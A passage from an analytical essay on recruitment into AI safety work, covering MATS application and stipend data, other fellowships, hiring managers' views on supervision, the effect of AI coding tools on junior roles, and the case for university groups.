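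Competition for MATS places increased much more clearly. In summer 2023, 461 people applied and 60 took part in the main research phase. For summer 2026, about 2,200 applied and MATS made about 120 offers, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of selection data whose authorship is hard to confirm. Applications grew almost fivefold while places roughly doubled.

Some of the selection methods favour people who are already known in AI safety. The same analysis found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted an applicant's chances better than any other type of reference. A student who has spent a summer helping a safety researcher can get such a reference, whereas an engineer at a bank has to rely on a manager who can describe her work in detail but is unknown to the mentors.

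The coding test, on which engineers should have an advantage, may be a poor guide to research ability. In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. But across three cohorts, the unsigned analysis found almost no relationship between fellows' scores and their mentors' later ratings. Programming may still be useful, since most people with low scores never got in, and small differences among good programmers may matter little.

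### What fellows are willing to earn

MATS's stipend also affected who could take part. Alumni said they would have participated for an average of $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come without pay. MATS and its funding partner therefore cut the stipend for winter 2023–24 from $40 to $30 an hour (about $4,800 a month), and the savings paid for about 18 more scholars. The cut makes sense if the aim is to train as many capable people as possible.

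The lower stipend makes less sense if the aim is to attract people with mortgages. MATS acknowledged that it had surveyed only people who had accepted the old stipend, which excluded anyone who had found it too low to accept. One alumnus said the money had signalled that the programme expected serious people and "not just fresh grads with nothing else to do".

By late 2026 the stipend was back at its old level. MATS offered $19,200, plus free housing and food, for the cohort starting in January 2027. The program lasts just under 12 weeks, so the stipend works out to about $40 an hour. The engineer in the household example would take home about $24,900 from her job over 12 weeks, so the stipend would replace roughly three-quarters of her pay. Free housing in Berkeley wouldn't help her much if her family were still paying for a house elsewhere. She would also have to consider what to do after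 the 12 weeks, since about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months.

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on a single unsuccessful MATS application, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors. MATS has since shortened the first form.

### Experienced people in other programmes

Other fellowships also admit people with long careers. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions both an 18-year-old undergraduate and a software engineer with 20 years' experience. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a physicist who did postdoctoral research at Yale and then worked in industry before taking up interpretability. These examples show that experienced applicants can get in, but not how many do, because the biographies were chosen to show variety.

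Policy programmes have made more deliberate efforts to include experienced professionals. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists senior fellows separately, including an associate professor of public administration at Texas A&M University. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS invited policy professionals who knew how government worked, especially those with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity, nuclear policy or US-China relations. The review gives a count of roughly 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and a guess that they produce several hundred fellows a year.

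The services aimed at mid-career people were much smaller. 80,000 Hours' headhunters had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, and BlueDot had awarded 84 career-transition grants by November 2026. Even if all of these people were experienced and none did a fellowship, they would equal about 6% of the lower estimate for fellows in 2026 alone. This comparison leaves out people whom AI companies and governments hired directly, such as the AI Security Institute's researchers.

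Leaders in the field still saw fellowships as one of the best ways in. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 people running AI safety organisations recommended to job hunters. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by five fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal.

### Why employers want people who need little supervision

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He chose organisations using MATS's knowledge of the field, and included laboratories, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most worked mainly on technical safety, so his conclusions about governance rest on fewer interviews. He reported his impressions of what people said rather than a count of their answers.

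Teichman concluded that organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Supervision gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, so an organisation with money for more staff may have nobody to manage them. Employers therefore look for people who can choose a problem and work on it without much help. MATS's mentors had described a similar pressure two years earlier, when 95% said that taking another scholar would leave them less time for their own projects.

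An example with invented numbers shows how much supervision can matter. A senior researcher produces work worth 10 points in a 40-hour week, so each hour she spends supervising reduces her own output by 0.25 points. A junior who produces 2 points a week but needs six hours of her time adds a net 0.5 points. Someone who produces 5 points and needs one hour adds 4.75, which is more than nine times the junior's net contribution from two and a half times the output.

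To find such people, employers rely mainly on the judgment of someone they trust who has worked with the applicant. Teichman heard that ordinary academic references were nearly useless, because every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships help by letting a known researcher watch a fellow for months. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

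BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A strong record could come from years in a profession or from a few impressive projects, so a 23-year-old with two good papers might suit them better than an engineer who had spent 15 years carrying out other people's designs.

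The shortage of research managers gives career changers a better opening. A research manager helps researchers plan their projects, deal with obstacles and finish on time. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* suggests that experienced project managers, people managers and executive coaches could do this well without being great researchers, though they'd need some familiarity with the research. MATS has hired such people. One of its research managers in London spent ten years as an actuary, building models of insurance risk and expanding a pricing team.

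MATS and BlueDot both train people for these jobs, and MATS needs research managers itself, so both have an interest in reporting a shortage. MATS's mentor numbers suggest that a large programme can find more supervisors. It had 15 mentors for 60 scholars in summer 2023, while *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Some mentors may have shared fellows, and advising someone for a summer is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so organisations hiring staff can't necessarily expand supervision as MATS did.

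Teichman distinguished safety research jobs, which test new ideas, from jobs that build those ideas into products without making the model worse at other things. Large AI companies often fill the second kind from their own engineering teams, because those engineers already know the systems. An experienced engineer might therefore reach safety work by first taking an ordinary engineering job at an AI company, though she would help build more capable AI in the meantime and might never get the transfer.

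### Whether AI tools replace junior researchers

Some of Teichman's interviewees at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that teams were beginning to let AI agents write entire features. They found senior engineers much better at using these agents. A senior engineer notices when code is poorly designed and tells the agent how to fix it, while a junior may accept the code and leave someone else to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

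In the earlier example, suppose AI tools let the junior produce 4 points a week instead of 2. If checking the extra work raises the supervision she needs from six hours to ten, she adds a net 1.5 points instead of 0.5, which makes her more worth hiring. If she needs more than 14 hours, she adds less than she did without the tools. The tools reduce demand for juniors when they produce work faster than anyone can check it, or when the senior researcher can give the same task directly to an agent.

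Kidd saw advantages for young people. The tools are so new that nobody has decades of practice with them, and someone who has used them every day may be better than an older engineer whose employer was slow to adopt them. He also thought the tools would lower the technical skill needed to contribute, which would make managing people and projects more valuable. He expected management to become the skill in greatest demand within a year or two.

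Coding agents probably help mid-career engineers on balance. An agent can write much of the PyTorch code that an engineer would otherwise have spent months learning to write, and her experience helps her judge whether the result will work in a large system. But that experience doesn't teach her which safety experiments are worth running. Interviewees called the ability to judge this "research taste", and an engineer new to the field may have no more of it than a good student.

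These are opinions about the future from people who were hiring in late 2025, so they are weak evidence that AI had already reduced junior jobs in AI safety. At the time, technical organisations still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on existing research programmes. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues based on 31 interviews in early 2024, had identified the same preference. When a reader asked how well that report's forecasts had held up, Teichman said he hadn't formally checked but thought they had been right in direction.

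Fellowships can keep growing for a year or two after employers stop wanting their graduates, because funders pay for places in advance and fellows take time to look for work. Their growth therefore does not show that juniors' job prospects are secure. Annual hiring figures from the same organisations, broken down by experience, would show a decline in junior hiring sooner.

### The case for continuing to recruit students

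Recruiting more students looks wasteful when fellowships already turn away almost everyone. If MATS rejects 2,000 people, an additional average applicant will probably be rejected too. This objection is stronger in 2026 than it would have been in 2022, because more people now hear about AI safety without a student group, and supervision is the scarce resource.

But MATS believes that a small number of exceptional people will account for most of its effect, which is why it is so selective. If it is right, a student group that produces one exceptional researcher has done a great deal of good even if 30 other members do nothing further. Fellowships also leave places empty, which suggests that they could use more strong applicants. The argument is plausible, but it supports any route that finds exceptional people, so recruiters would still need to know whether student groups find them more cheaply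 than, say, advertising to physicists does.

Students can also become useful quickly. Mentors assessed 56 scholars in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, where almost half the cohort were students. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI laboratory. These were predictions by people who had chosen the scholars, and MATS's summary didn't give separate figures for students. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison with an engineer, which assumed that the student needed five years of preparation. It may be better to compare an engineer with a student who is already good at research.

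University groups are still cheap to support. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety groups at universities, had only three employees until spring 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that this model works because the groups reach many promising people and their organisers gain experience well before anyone employs them. It found no equivalent for senior professionals that could grow as easily.

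Groups also provide the context that experienced applicants often lack. Someone who has run a group for two years has probably explained the main arguments dozens of times, invited researchers to speak and followed what happened to former members. This is useful preparation for field-building, but most organisers want to become researchers. They often study computer science, and technical jobs usually pay better. According to the review, Kairos's recent work has led more organisers to consider field-building as a career.

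A reader of the review objected that AI safety was ignoring experienced organisers in other movements. Environmental, labour, religious and health movements have spent decades recruiting volunteers and running local groups, and employ tens of thousands of people to do it. The reader suspected that the field either hadn't looked in the right places or was happy with the people it already had. Such organisers would have to learn about AI, but they may know more than recent graduates about keeping a movement going.

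Kairos could help test this by hiring a few organisers from other movements alongside former student leaders, then comparing how many members of their groups are still active a year later. It could also support evening groups for professionals near large employers, and it could do both without giving up the university groups.

### New places and jobs in late 2026

Fellowships continued to grow in the second half of 2026. MATS added an autumn cohort from 28 September to 4 December and advertised another for January 2027. OpenAI created the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, to run from September 2026 to February 2027, and invited outside researchers, engineers and practitioners to work with its mentors. Experienced people were therefore eligible, but OpenAI also described the fellowship as a way to develop "the next generation of talent".

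BlueDot Stories, a podcast, reported that MATS had grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and planned to become ten times larger. If the 175 were one year's fellows, the plan would mean 1,750 a year. If MATS split them into three equal cohorts and kept its summer 2026 ratio of fellows to mentors, it would need nearly 490 mentors at a time. In early 2024, MATS had estimated that there were only about 500 technical safety researchers in the world.

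Some employers were growing fast enough to hire many of these people. Kidd said in January that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. Funders were also growing. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, according to the spring review, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Teams growing this fast soon need managers, and Kidd said employers increasingly asked whether a new recruit could become one.

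MATS made changes that could bring in a wider mix of people. By November it had a track for founders and field-builders and another for systems security, alongside policy and technical research. A manager with no research record could apply to the founder and field-builder track, although she would still compete with people who had spent years in AI safety groups.

Most fellows seemed to be finding work. In January 2026, MATS (2026) said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In November it gave a figure of 75% for people who had taken part before 2026. The fall may not mean that the job market had become worse, because the later figure includes everyone from 2025, many of whom would have spent part of the year in an extension and had less time to look for a job.
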